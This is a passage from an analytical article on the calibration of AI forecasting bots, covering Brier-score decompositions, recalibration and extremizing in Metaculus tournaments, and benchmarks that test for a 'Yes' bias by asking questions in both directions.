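| As informed as the Pros | 44 points | 0.124 |

All three forecasters would have calibration plots on the diagonal. The figure for the Pros seems realistic, since Lu reports a mean Brier score of 0.122 for them on 41 of the fourth-quarter questions.

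*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) describes another way to split the score, grouping questions by outcome instead of by forecast. One part depends on how far the average forecast is from 100% on "Yes" questions and from 0% on "No" questions. The other part is the spread of forecasts within each group. With averages of 50% and 24%, the first part is about 0.122, roughly three-quarters of the score in the table for a forecaster like the top bot. Because the forecasts are already calibrated, recalibration can't reduce the first part without adding at least as much to the spread, so the bot would need better information to improve its score.

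This also means that a bot can make few low forecasts and still be well calibrated. If 2% events and 12% events are equally common, a bot that can't tell them apart should give both about 7%. Its calibration plot will look fine, but it will score worse than a forecaster that can distinguish them.

### Shrinking towards the base rate

A forecaster with weak evidence should make its forecasts less extreme by moving them towards the base rate. Suppose 20% of questions resolve "Yes", and a forecaster gives a probability of 5% to half of the questions and 35% to the other half. Its evidence is weaker than it thinks, so the events happen 15% of the time in the first half and 25% in the second.

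| Adjustment | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% and 35% | 0.168 |
| Two-thirds of the way to 20% | 15% and 25% | 0.158 |
| Two-thirds of the way to 50% | 35% and 45% | 0.198 |
| Answer 20% every time | 20% | 0.160 |

Moving the forecasts towards 20% corrects the overconfidence exactly, but moving them towards 50% by the same fraction makes every forecast 20 points too high and the score worse than with no adjustment. Answering 20% every time, regardless of the evidence, would score better.

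Because 50% is not a neutral fallback on a question set that mostly resolves "No", instructions to avoid overconfidence may make forecasts worse unless they also specify which way to adjust the probabilities. Godzin's prompt warned of overconfidence and gave a base rate, which indicated the direction.

A rate for the whole platform is only a starting point, because the right fallback depends on the question. It should be much lower than 35% for a nuclear detonation this month and higher for a popular incumbent's victory. A forecaster that fell back on the platform's rate for every question could have a mean gap of zero and still be much too high on remote events and too low on likely ones.

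### Newer models on the same questions

Lu later gave questions from the same two quarters to twelve models, including several released in 2025. They were decently calibrated on events they rated below 10%, so the earlier tendency to avoid low probabilities had apparently faded. They were typically overconfident on events they rated likely. GPT-4.1's calibration curve stayed close to the diagonal up to about 70% and then fell well below it, and Qwen3-32B gave probabilities near 100% to events that happened about half the time.

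A "Yes" bias could partly explain this, because it also makes high forecasts too high. Good calibration below 10% is only weak evidence against such a bias. A bias large enough that events forecast at 50% happen only 37% of the time would raise a correct forecast of 6% to 10%, and that difference is hard to detect with a few dozen questions in the bin.

Lu also concludes that the Pros forecast far better than the best model, o3, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against o3's 0.1352. But the Pros' figure is a median across questions, while o3's is an average. The Pros' average was 0.1573. That doesn't show that o3 forecast better, because its score covers 334 questions and the Pros answered only 157.

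The plots changed when Lu also asked the models to write a scene, set on the day the question resolved, in which two famous forecasters discuss what happened. With this prompt, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. In the terms used here, the models leaned towards "No". Lu calls them extremely underconfident, but hedging towards 50% can't make a forecast of 50% too low.

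## Correcting bots' probabilities after the fact: Metaculus's 2025 tournaments

If a bot's errors follow a pattern, its owner can correct the probabilities without changing the model. Metaculus used the logistic equation to do this for bots from its tournaments in the first two quarters of 2025. The correction improved the bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on binary questions (p = 0.00052) and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions (p = 0.000053). The multiple-choice gain looks small partly because each forecast spreads its probability over several options, most of them unlikely.

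Metaculus now recommends the correction to bot makers as one of the better-supported techniques, though it says the gains are small. Its summary of the result leaves out the fitted slopes and intercepts.

### What a gain of 0.016 implies

If a correction makes forecasts calibrated, the Brier score improves by the average squared difference between the old forecasts and the new ones. The square root of the 0.016 improvement is about 0.126, so the typical correction was large, at nearly 13 percentage points. The improvement was also about two-fifths of the 0.040 gap in late 2024 between the Brier scores of a calibrated forecaster as informed as the top bot and one as informed as the Pros.

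However, the figure is an average over bots, and a minority of poor ones may account for most of it. For example, if a quarter of the bots gained 0.055 each and the rest gained 0.003 each, the average would be 0.016. A leading bot might therefore gain little.

The size of the gain also doesn't identify the fault. The table shows four forecasters on the earlier invented set, in which 80 questions have a 10% chance of "Yes" and 20 have a 60% chance. A perfect correction would improve each forecaster's score by 0.016.

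| Fault | Forecasts for 10% and 60% events | Mean gap | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 24% and 55% | +10 points | 0 | 1.9 |
| Lean towards "Yes" | 21% and 78% | +12 points | −0.86 | 1 |
| Lean towards "No" | 4% and 35% | −10 points | +1.04 | 1 |
| Overconfidence | 0.05% and 80% | −4 points | 0 | 0.29 |

A gain from the correction therefore shows that the bots were miscalibrated on those questions, but not why. Even a negative intercept with a slope of 1 could arise merely because the bots expected the wrong mix of "Yes" and "No" outcomes.

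Metaculus also doesn't specify in its summary whether it measured the gains on questions left out of the fit. An equation with two adjustable numbers will tend to fit the data used to choose them slightly better than it fits new data. For an already calibrated forecaster, the spurious gain is roughly twice its Brier score divided by the number of questions. The two tournaments had about 440 binary questions in total, so a bot that answered them all and scored around 0.15 would gain only about 0.0007 from overfitting. A bot with the same score that answered 40 questions would gain 0.0075, nearly half the reported average. Overfitting could therefore plausibly explain the gains of bots that answered few questions, but it is a poor explanation for regular participants.

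The p-values also need to be read with care because every bot faced the same outcomes. A test that counts each bot as an independent observation would overstate the evidence, as the test on 1,007 forecasts did in the study of twelve models. Still, luck is unlikely to have produced most of the gain. With 440 independent questions, chance typically moves the share of "Yes" outcomes less than 2 percentage points from what calibrated forecasts imply, and correcting an error of that size would improve the Brier score by only about 0.0003.

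### Carrying a correction to the next tournament

A correction is useful only if it works on questions that have not yet resolved, and those may have a different mix of outcomes. In the second quarter of 2025, 20% of the binary questions resolved "Yes" (log-odds of −1.39), and in spring 2026, 33% did (−0.71). An intercept fitted to the first base rate is off by 0.68 on the second set, or a factor of about 2 in the odds.

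For example, suppose a bot's forecasts would be calibrated on a set where half the outcomes are "Yes", and that the evidence that goes with each outcome stays the same across sets.

| Bot's forecast | Corrected with the fit from the 20% set | Correct value on the 33% set |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% |
| 80% | 50% | 66% |
| 90% | 69% | 82% |

The old correction can be useless on the new set. The simulated forecaster gives 80% to four-fifths of the events that happen and to one-fifth of those that don't, and 20% to the rest. On the old set, where 20% of outcomes are "Yes", subtracting 1.39 from its log-odds improves its Brier score by 0.042. On the new set, where 33% are "Yes", the same correction turns its lean towards "Yes" into a lean towards "No", and miscalibration adds 0.0122 to its score, compared with 0.0124 without the correction.

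The old intercept would still be right if the bot's lean had nothing to do with the mix it expected, or if the newer set contained more questions about events that were visibly likely. A bot maker can't know in advance which of these holds, but comparing the intercepts fitted to the two tournaments afterwards helps to identify the cause of the lean. If the bot leans towards "Yes" whatever the mix, the intercepts should be about the same. If the bot expects a fixed and wrong mix, the newer one should be higher by about 0.68.

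OpenAI's o3 model would suit this check because Metaculus ran a bot with o3 and the news service AskNews in both tournaments. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the prompt as generally unchanged since 2024. With about 200 binary questions in the first tournament and 170 in the second, the difference between the two intercepts has a standard error of roughly 0.28 if the slope is held at 1. A change of 0.68 would be statistically significant about two times in three.

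The slope should carry over to new questions better than the intercept, because a change in the mix of outcomes doesn't affect the slope when the evidence for each outcome stays the same. But the slope falls if the bot has weaker evidence on the new questions' topics and its forecasts are just as spread out. It can also change when the bot maker switches to a new model, which most competitors do every few months.

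A sensible compromise is to keep the old slope and choose a new intercept that makes the corrected forecasts average the share of "Yes" outcomes expected in the next set. Someone who expects a share between 20% and 33% could aim for 26%. If the true share fell anywhere in that range, the intercept would be off by at most about 0.34, or a factor of 1.4 in the odds.

### Withholding the "Yes" forecasts

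One competitor in the second quarter of 2025, whom Metaculus identifies only as "Bot N", dealt with a suspected "Yes" bias more drastically. The bot maker found that in the previous quarter the bot had done well on binary questions where it predicted "No", but badly on multiple-choice questions and on binary questions where it predicted "Yes". For the new tournament, the bot maker therefore withheld every binary forecast above 50% to avoid "positive bias". The bot maker came to see this as a mistake, because the bot was "simply out-scored by bots that simply answered them correctly".

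The evidence for a bias was weak. When most questions resolve "No", a forecaster that is equally good at recognising both outcomes still gets a much larger share of its "Yes" calls wrong than of its "No" calls. Comparing the bot's scores with its rivals' on the same questions would remove only part of this problem, because choosing the questions on which a bot gave a high probability tends to select cases where it overestimated.

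Withholding high forecasts also leaves the low ones uncorrected, and a "Yes" bias makes those too high as well. Withholding the high ones can even widen the mean gap between forecasts and outcomes. The hedging forecaster that gives 25% to 10% events and 55% to 60% events has a mean gap of 11 points on all 100 questions. If it withholds its 20 forecasts of 55%, which were the only ones that were too low, the remaining 80 forecasts are all 25% against a base rate of 10%, so the gap rises to 15 points.

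The scoring system is another reason to answer, because Metaculus ranks bots by their total score relative to other bots and a skipped question adds nothing. Suppose a bot gives 70% to events that happen half the time, while its rivals all give them 40%. On average, submitting 70% loses about 7 points per question, skipping scores 0, and submitting a corrected forecast of 50% gains about 2. Correcting a forecast that is reliably too high keeps the information it contains, which would be lost if the bot skipped the question.

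It is hard to say how much the policy hurt Bot N, because in the same season its maker also switched models, stopped averaging several forecasts per question, and gave up on multiple-choice questions after about two weeks. Judging by the account, upgrading the model, answering every question and continuing to average would probably have done much better.

### Two systems that recalibrate

Phan and colleagues built the bot FiveThirtyNine on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024. Its announcement, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, claims that it performs roughly as well as crowds of experienced forecasters, and sometimes better. On 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved, the bot's Brier score was 0.0999 before Platt scaling and 0.0934 after it, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. The correction therefore moved the bot from behind the crowd to ahead of it, but nobody applied the same correction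 to the crowd's forecasts.

The improvement of 0.0065 corresponds to a typical change of about 8 percentage points per forecast. If the researchers had fitted the correction to the same 177 questions, overfitting would account for only about 0.001 of the improvement, but that would be more than half of the bot's 0.0018 lead over the crowd. The lead could also easily be due to chance. Even if the two Brier scores differed by only about 0.05 on a typical question, the standard error of the average difference would be nearly 0.004.

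A more serious doubt is whether the bot was forecasting at all on some questions. Critics suspect that it had access to later information, because search engines often misdate articles and the model may have learned about events that happened after its stated cut-off. Halawi also reported informally in September 2024 that the results did not replicate on a different set of questions.

Leaked information would distort the correction as well as the score. Suppose a bot finds hints of the outcome in some articles but doesn't make its forecasts extreme enough to reflect them. Events it puts at 80% might then happen 95% of the time, so the fitted correction would push its forecasts toward the extremes. In live use, where there are no such hints, the same correction would make the bot overconfident.

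*AIA Forecaster* describes a system that also recalibrates, with Platt scaling as its last step. Several agents first search for news, basing each new query on what they have already found, and a supervising model reconciles their forecasts. On two rounds of ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, the system scored 0.108, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. The paper reports leaked information in 1.65% of search results. In a live test on 64 prediction markets, the system scored 0.1002, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from the market consensus.

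These final scores reflect search, reconciliation and recalibration together, so they are not evidence that recalibration alone helps. Platt scaling without an intercept only moves forecasts away from 50% or towards it. It is safer to apply to questions with a different base rate, but it can't remove a "Yes" bias. For example, if a bot gives 55% to events that happen 40% of the time, doubling its log-odds raises the forecast to 60%, which is further from 40%.

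### Pushing forecasts away from 50% or from the base rate

Forecasters call this stretching "extremizing". The usual argument for it is that when many people each hold a different piece of evidence pointing the same way, the average of their forecasts understates what they know together. Peker and Wilkening list other reasons why averages tend to be too cautious. For example, people overestimate the chance of rare events, and random errors near 0% or 100% can only push a forecast towards the middle.

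A more general version of the formula stretches a forecast away from any chosen anchor:

log-odds of new forecast = log-odds of anchor + k × (log-odds of old forecast − log-odds of anchor)

With k above 1, the forecast moves away from the anchor. The choice of anchor matters most for forecasts between the base rate and 50%, as the following table shows for k = 2.

| Old forecast | Pushed away from 50% | Pushed away from 20% |
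|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 20% | 6% | 20% |
| 35% | 22% | 54% |
| 60% | 69% | 90% |

A forecast of 35% is below 50% but well above a base rate of 20%. Pushing it away from 50% lowers it, treating it as a cautious "No", while pushing it away from 20% raises it, treating it as a cautious sign that the event is unusually likely. Many forecasts fall between the base rate and 50% when questions mostly resolve "No", so an analyst who pushes them away from the wrong one will move them in the wrong direction.

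Peker and Wilkening use the crowd's shared prior as the anchor. They estimate it by asking people for a second number, their guess at the average of everyone else's forecasts. Someone whose private evidence is neutral has no reason to expect the others to differ in either direction, so the guess should equal the person's own forecast. The researchers fit a straight line to the answers:

guess = c + d × own forecast

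Along the line, the guess equals the forecast at c/(1 − d), which serves as the estimated prior. For example, if c = 0.21 and d = 0.4, the estimated prior is 35%.

They tested the method on 910 tasks, in which people judged scientific statements, the prices of artworks, trivia about American football and whether the largest city in each US state is its capital. The capitals are an example of a misleading starting point. The largest city is the capital in only about a third of states, but a well-known city may sound like a capital, so a crowd can lean towards "true" on a false statement. If the crowd gave that statement a 60% chance of being true, moving the probability further from 50% would make it less accurate. In a preliminary version of the paper, the new method improved calibration compared with several alternatives.

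This argument applies less well to a typical bot. Each of Metaculus's own bots combines five answers that share almost all their evidence. Averaging them removes random variation, but it doesn't combine separate knowledge the way averaging a crowd's forecasts does. A bot that combines different models, each with its own research, is a better candidate for extremizing. Even then, the fitted slope is a better guide than the general argument, because the models may already be overconfident.

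Extremizing away from the base rate also assumes that the bot started from the base rate. If the bot instead has a "Yes" bias, it may have inflated a correct 20% to 35%, and the adjustment in the table's last column would raise that further, to 54%.

### Disagreement among bot makers

Bot makers have disagreed about these corrections since at least early 2025. Of the ten prize winners whose survey answers appear in Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, three adjusted their forecasts using a past calibration curve, one extremized, and five set a maximum and minimum forecast. One anonymous respondent, "Bot A", doubted that manual calibration helped and thought it could become harmful as models improved. They also noted that averaging many runs blunts extreme forecasts, which in their experience score a little better. Another, "Bot E", thought that "haircutting predictions is still underrated",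 meaning that bot makers should trim their forecasts more.

Each of these views may be right for some bots. A bot's forecasts need trimming if its slope is 0.7, extremizing if it is 1.4, and neither if it is 1. The concern raised for Bot A about newer models is an example of the transfer problem, because a correction fitted to an old model's errors adds error to the forecasts of a better model that doesn't make them.

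The disagreement continued in 2026. *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers*, which collects 37 answers from the spring tournament, lists extremizing and calibration after the fact as contested. It lists avoiding overconfidence as common advice, although extremizing makes forecasts more confident. Metaculus used AI to identify these themes and warns that some may reflect common misperceptions, since few bot makers can run controlled comparisons.

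In survey figures from Metaculus's *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, bots that extremized in spring 2026 tended to score lower than other bots (correlation −0.30 across 41 bots, p = 0.055). Metaculus tested 33 features, and after adjusting for this the result was far from significant (q = 0.365, where Metaculus required less than 0.05). Because the correlation compares different bots, it may also reflect weaker models or poorer research among those that extremized.

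Such correlations can be unstable. Among prize winners in autumn 2025, capping had a correlation of +0.48 with score (p = 0.005), but across 41 bots in spring 2026 the correlation was −0.03. The groups differ, since the first included only winners, but the later result does not support the earlier one. Capping would also do little about a "Yes" bias because it changes only the most extreme forecasts. For example, it would not lower a 35% forecast that should be 20%.

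The tournament's scoring rule makes extremizing risky over a single season. Lowering a forecast from 5% to 1% gains about 4 points if the event doesn't happen and loses about 161 if it does, so one event that happens cancels the gains from about 39 that don't. The change raises the average score only if such events happen less than 2.5% of the time. A bot may answer only a few dozen questions of this kind in a tournament, too few to show whether a higher score came from a sound correction or from luck.

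Coarse forecasts also limit what recalibration can correct. One bot maker in Metaculus's second-quarter survey reported that models generally gave probabilities in steps of 5 or 10 percentage points, even when asked for precision to the nearest point. If a model gives 5% both to events with a 1% chance and to events with a 9% chance, recalibration can change that 5% but cannot separate the two groups.

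Bot makers could settle much of the disagreement without building new bots. Recalibration uses only the probabilities a bot has already produced, so a bot maker can fit the correction on one season's forecasts, apply it to the next season's, and compare the corrected and original scores question by question. This comparison holds the model, research and outcomes constant, which a survey of different bots cannot do.

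## Experiments that ask the same question in both directions

Asking a bot each question twice, once as written and once in reverse, can reveal a "Yes" bias before the questions resolve. Exactly one of the two versions will resolve "Yes", so their probabilities should sum to 100%. If the bot's probabilities sum to more than that, it favours whichever outcome the question names. The check doesn't use outcomes, so neither an imbalance of "No" outcomes nor a run of luck can affect it.

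The bot has to answer the reversed question without seeing its first answer. Relabelling the outcomes, as in the simulated examples, only subtracts the first forecast from 100%, so the two forecasts would add up to 100% however biased the bot was.

### Separating wording from belief

For a question Q, the pair excess is the amount by which the two probabilities exceed 1:

s = P(Q) + P(not Q) − 1

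The same two answers also give a wording-free forecast. It is the average of the bot's direct estimate and the estimate implied by its answer to the reversed question:

r = (P(Q) + 1 − P(not Q)) / 2

Therefore, P(Q) = r + s/2 and P(not Q) = (1 − r) + s/2, so each answer includes half of the pair excess.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 questions resolve "Yes". A bot's forecasts average 38% on the questions as written and 70% on the reversed versions, so its average pair excess is 8 points.

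| | Average forecast | Resolved "Yes" | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions as written | 38% | 20% | +18 points |
| Reversed questions | 70% | 80% | −10 points |
| Wording-free forecast r | 34% | 20% | +14 points |

Wording accounts for 4 points of the 18-point gap on the original questions, and belief accounts for the other 14. A lean that adds 4 points to both answers cancels out in r, because r subtracts one answer from the other. The remaining 14 points are therefore an error about the events themselves. The bot might be hedging, or it might expect too many of these events to happen. Fitting the logistic equation to r instead of the original forecasts would help to tell which.

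Errors from wording and belief can also cancel out. A bot with a pair excess of 10 points and beliefs that are 5 points too low has a mean gap of zero on the original questions. A pair excess of zero doesn't show that a bot is accurate, since a bot that always answers 50% has one too.

The wording effect cancels exactly only if it adds the same number of points to both answers. If it adds 0.5 to the log-odds of both, a belief of 10% produces answers of 15.5% and 93.7%, and r is 10.9%. Averaging the two estimates in log-odds recovers the 10%. The pair excess here is 9 points, but the same shift in log-odds produces an excess of 24 points when the belief is 50%. A pair excess measured on events near 50% therefore can't be applied directly to unlikely events.

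This test needs far fewer questions than a comparison with outcomes. Under Miller's formula, 31 pairs are enough to detect an average excess of 5 points if the pair excess varies by about 10 points from pair to pair, which is typical of the models described next. Detecting a 5-point mean gap against outcomes takes 565 to 785 questions.

### Asking for the chances of success and failure

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) ran this test on sixteen models from eight providers. They wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each on academic life, business, everyday tasks, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a student who has attended most classes is preparing for a final exam. The model gives the probability that the student passes and, in a separate request, the probability that the student does not pass. In one example, GPT-5.4 answered 72% and 20%, a pair excess of −8 points,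 although its average over all the scenarios was +10.0. Each model answered every question five to ten times. Cho and Koshiyama treat answers of exactly 50% as refusals and leave them out, but including them doesn't change any model's direction.

| Model | Average pair excess | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 points | +13.6 to +19.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +13.1 | +10.6 to +15.6 |
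| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | +10.9 to +15.3 |
| Mistral Large | +12.2 | +9.5 to +14.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | +11.2 | +9.0 to +13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +10.3 | +8.4 to +12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | +8.2 to +11.8 |
| Mistral Small | +9.6 | +6.6 to +12.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +9.6 | +6.9 to +12.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +6.3 | +4.4 to +8.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 | +3.2 to +9.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +5.1 | +3.4 to +6.9 |
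| GLM-4.5-Air | +5.0 | +2.6 to +7.5 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 | +2.1 to +6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 | −6.7 to −3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | −9.5 to −6.0 |

Fourteen models gave the two outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%, while two Claude models gave probabilities that added up to less. An excess of 10 percentage points means that wording raises each forecast by about 5 points.

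Cho and Koshiyama call a positive excess optimism and a negative one pessimism, but the formula treats good and bad outcomes identically. A model that gave every success 90% and every failure 10% would score zero, despite being very optimistic. In their opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The excess is −15 points, which would count as pessimism. The benchmark measures a lean towards whichever outcome the question names, so it is more relevant to a "Yes" bias than its title suggests.

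They also report six of the models' averages separately for good and bad outcomes, based on a smaller set of runs. The last column adds the wording-free forecast calculated from those averages.

| Model | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Wording-free chance of good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 56% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 56% | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 54% | 51% | 51% |
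| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48% | 56% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 49% | 47% |

The models hardly differ in optimism once the wording effect is removed. The supposedly optimistic Gemini Pro 3.1 gives good outcomes a 46% chance, while the supposedly pessimistic Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives them 51%. The scenarios are invented and never resolve, so nobody can tell which figure is more accurate.

The lean seems to be a stable property of each model on this task. In a comparison of seventeen models in six languages, the pair excess had a standard deviation of 7.2 points between models, but only 1.5 points between languages for the same model. Changing the amount of detail in the prompt didn't reverse the direction of any model's lean. A warning about optimism bias lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate from 49.5% to 46.0%. Cho and Koshiyama say this removed only about a third of the model's 10-point excess.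 But if both answers in each pair fell by 3.5 points, the excess fell by 7, so the warning may have worked better than they suggest.

### How training changes the lean

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a system trained to continue text into a chat assistant. Both versions of each model have the same architecture and initial training.

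| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
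| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the excess in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. It can clearly change the lean by a lot, but it doesn't reliably make models coherent. The excess moved closer to zero in five of the eleven models and further away in six.

The evidence that each developer's training pushes in a fixed direction is weaker. If the directions were random, four Llama models would all move upwards one time in sixteen. Models from one developer also share much of their training, so the four aren't fully independent trials. The untrained versions often failed to give a usable answer. About 60% of replies from the two larger Llama models were usable, and only 11% from Mistral's. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness while Qwen's put more weight on truthfulness, but they haven't tested this explanation.

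### Altered scientific claims

A much larger experiment, in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), used real events but imperfect reversals. The researchers collected 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. They turned many of these results into questions about whether a method would achieve the result by the month it appeared, so the right answer was always "Yes". A language model then changed a threshold, an outcome or a condition in the claims so that the source no longer supported them. For example, one altered question asked whether any system would reach 90% on a coding benchmark by June 2025. The study counts "No" as the right answer to every altered question. A second model checked the questions, leaving 2,755 originals and 3,656 altered versions.

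The bias index is a model's accuracy on the originals minus its accuracy on the altered versions. A model that always answers "Yes" scores +1, and one that always answers "No" scores −1.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered versions | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.932 | 0.092 | +0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.635 | 0.397 | +0.24 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.467 | 0.492 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.700 | −0.43 |
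| GPT-4o | 0.190 | 0.766 | −0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.176 | 0.776 | −0.60 |

Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4 leaned towards "Yes", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B leaned towards "No". None of the six models could distinguish the original claims from the altered versions. GPT-5.4, for instance, answered "Yes" to 64% of the originals and 60% of the altered versions. Always answering "No" would have been right 57% of the time, more often than any of the models.

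The bias index resembles the pair excess. It equals the share of "Yes" answers on the originals, plus the share on the altered versions, minus 1. But an altered claim isn't the logical opposite of the original. Raising a threshold produces a second, harder claim, whereas the opposite of reaching the threshold is staying below it. A forecaster can therefore coherently doubt both claims. Answering "No" to both may be sensible, since very specific results seldom appear by a given month, so the negative scores are weak evidence of a bias. The study also asked for "Yes" or "No" instead of a probability. A model that puts every claim at 45% and answers accordingly would score −1 despite leaning only slightly toward "No".

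Some of the altered claims may also be true. One original claim was that interactions between metal atoms dominate the effects of the oxide support in certain catalysts. The altered version applied only to particles smaller than 2 nanometres, and the source's abstract isn't enough to tell whether that version is true. With web access, GPT-5.4 found the paper and answered "Yes" without accounting for the added condition. If bots do this on forecasting platforms, they will have a "Yes" bias that comes from overlooking details in the resolution criteria, not from a preference for the word "Yes".

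Llama's lean toward "Yes" is harder to justify because its answers are inconsistent. Wu and colleagues also asked each model to predict the month in which each original result would appear. At least half of Llama's predicted dates were four or more months too late, which put them past the deadline in the corresponding yes-or-no question. Yet Llama answered "Yes" to 93% of the yes-or-no questions, so the two sets of answers must conflict on at least two-fifths of the claims. Its "Yes" answers apparently had little to do with the dates it predicted.

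### Reversing real forecasting questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, reversed questions of the kind that bots actually face. They took 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, and generated others from news articles. GPT-4o wrote the reversed versions, including the resolution criteria, and another model call rejected any that weren't true opposites. Their measure of inconsistency is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against both forecasts. With p for the probability of the question and q for that of its reverse, it is:

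violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

A pair of answers scores zero if the two probabilities add up to 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% score 0.01, the threshold for failure. The same 10-point discrepancy scores higher when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. For example, answers of 89% and 1% score about 0.06.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on 58% of the pairs from forecasting platforms and 52% of those from news articles. Its average violations were 0.07 and 0.08, respectively. For two forecasts near 50%, a violation of 0.07 means that their sum is about 26 points away from 100%.

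The measure ignores direction, so these failure rates are not evidence of a "Yes" bias. Answering 55% to both a question and its reversal gets the same score as answering 45% to both. Much of the inconsistency may also be unrelated to reversing the question. When Paleka and colleagues reworded questions without changing their meaning, o1-mini failed 56% and 53% of the time, almost exactly as often as when they reversed them. Keeping the plus and minus signs in the pair excess is useful because inconsistency with no preferred direction then averages out.

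More consistent forecasters were not reliably more accurate. On the platform questions, models with larger violations on reversed pairs tended to have worse Brier scores (correlation 0.60), but on the news questions the correlation was weaker and negative (−0.36). The researchers also built a forecaster that adjusts GPT-4o-mini's answers to make them agree with each other. This improved consistency on the adjusted pairs but did not reliably improve accuracy.

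The small effect on accuracy is unsurprising. If a bot's beliefs are right on average, a pair excess of 10 points on every question adds only 5 points to each forecast, and removing it improves the Brier score by 0.0025. Removing a wording effect improves the score more when the beliefs are also too high. In the invented example with a gap of 18 points, removing the 4 points that come from wording improves the score by about 0.013 if the errors are the same on every question.

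### Leans towards "No" in classification

Studies of classification have reported biases toward both "Yes" and "No". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tested five models on 3,394 English questions about legal texts. It asked each question with two neutral options, such as "Valid" and "Void", and then in several yes-or-no forms. When "Yes" stood for the first option, all five models answered "No" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the second option. Four of the models also appeared to answer "No" more often when the question was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so the study concluded that the models favour the word "No" regardless of its meaning.

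The comparison behind that second result uses the wrong baseline. Answering "No" to the disagreement question means the clause is valid, but the study compares the number of these answers with the number of "Void" answers to the neutral question. All five models gave fewer "No" answers to the disagreement question than "Valid" answers to the neutral one. The published counts also allow a direct test. Agreeing and disagreeing are opposites, so the shares of "Yes" answers to the agreement and disagreement questions should sum to 100%.

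| Model | "Yes" to agreeing | "Yes" to disagreeing | Sum minus 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | +26 points |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | +20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | +28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | +30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −2 |

On this test, four of the five models lean towards "Yes" in English and GPT-4o is nearly neutral. By the same calculation, all five lean towards "Yes" in Polish, and the results in German are mixed. The English counts do support the conclusion that models judge fewer clauses valid (or give fewer of the equivalent answers in other tasks) when asked to agree or disagree than when choosing between two neutral labels.

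Results on logic problems vary even more. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* compares 29 models' accuracy on problems whose answer is "Yes" with their accuracy on problems whose answer is "No". A typical problem gives the premise that someone must be at a party and asks whether they will probably be there. Fifteen models did better when the answer was "Yes" and fourteen when it was "No". Accuracy on "Yes" problems minus accuracy on "No" problems ranged from +84 points for Qwen3-0.6B, which answered "Yes" to almost everything, to −66 points for the smallest Gemma 4 model. Of the nine models that beat chance on both kinds of problem, seven did better when the answer was "No".

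### Whether models misread the reversed question

Negated wording is harder to understand, so an incoherent pair in any of these experiments may reflect a reading error instead of a preference. The logic benchmark provides strong evidence for this. The models were right on about 70% of problems with affirmative wording, whatever the form of the question. Their accuracy fell to between 49% and 58% with most negated forms, and to 29% with "Does it not follow that...?"

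Small changes in how a question is negated can even reverse a model's apparent bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Yes" to 24% of questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid", but to 85% of the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid". This may be because "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement. The benchmark also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever possible, whereas forecasting bots write out their reasoning before giving a number.

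Misreading produces a different pattern from a "Yes" bias. If a model overlooks the word "not", it gives both questions the same probability. The pair excess is then −60 points for an event forecast at 20% and +60 points for one at 80%. On a set of mostly unlikely events, misreading would produce an apparent lean towards "No", so it could not explain a lean towards "Yes". It would also pull r towards 50%, which looks like hedging. Comparing the pair excess on low and high forecasts can help separate misreading from a wording effect, which should have the same sign on both.

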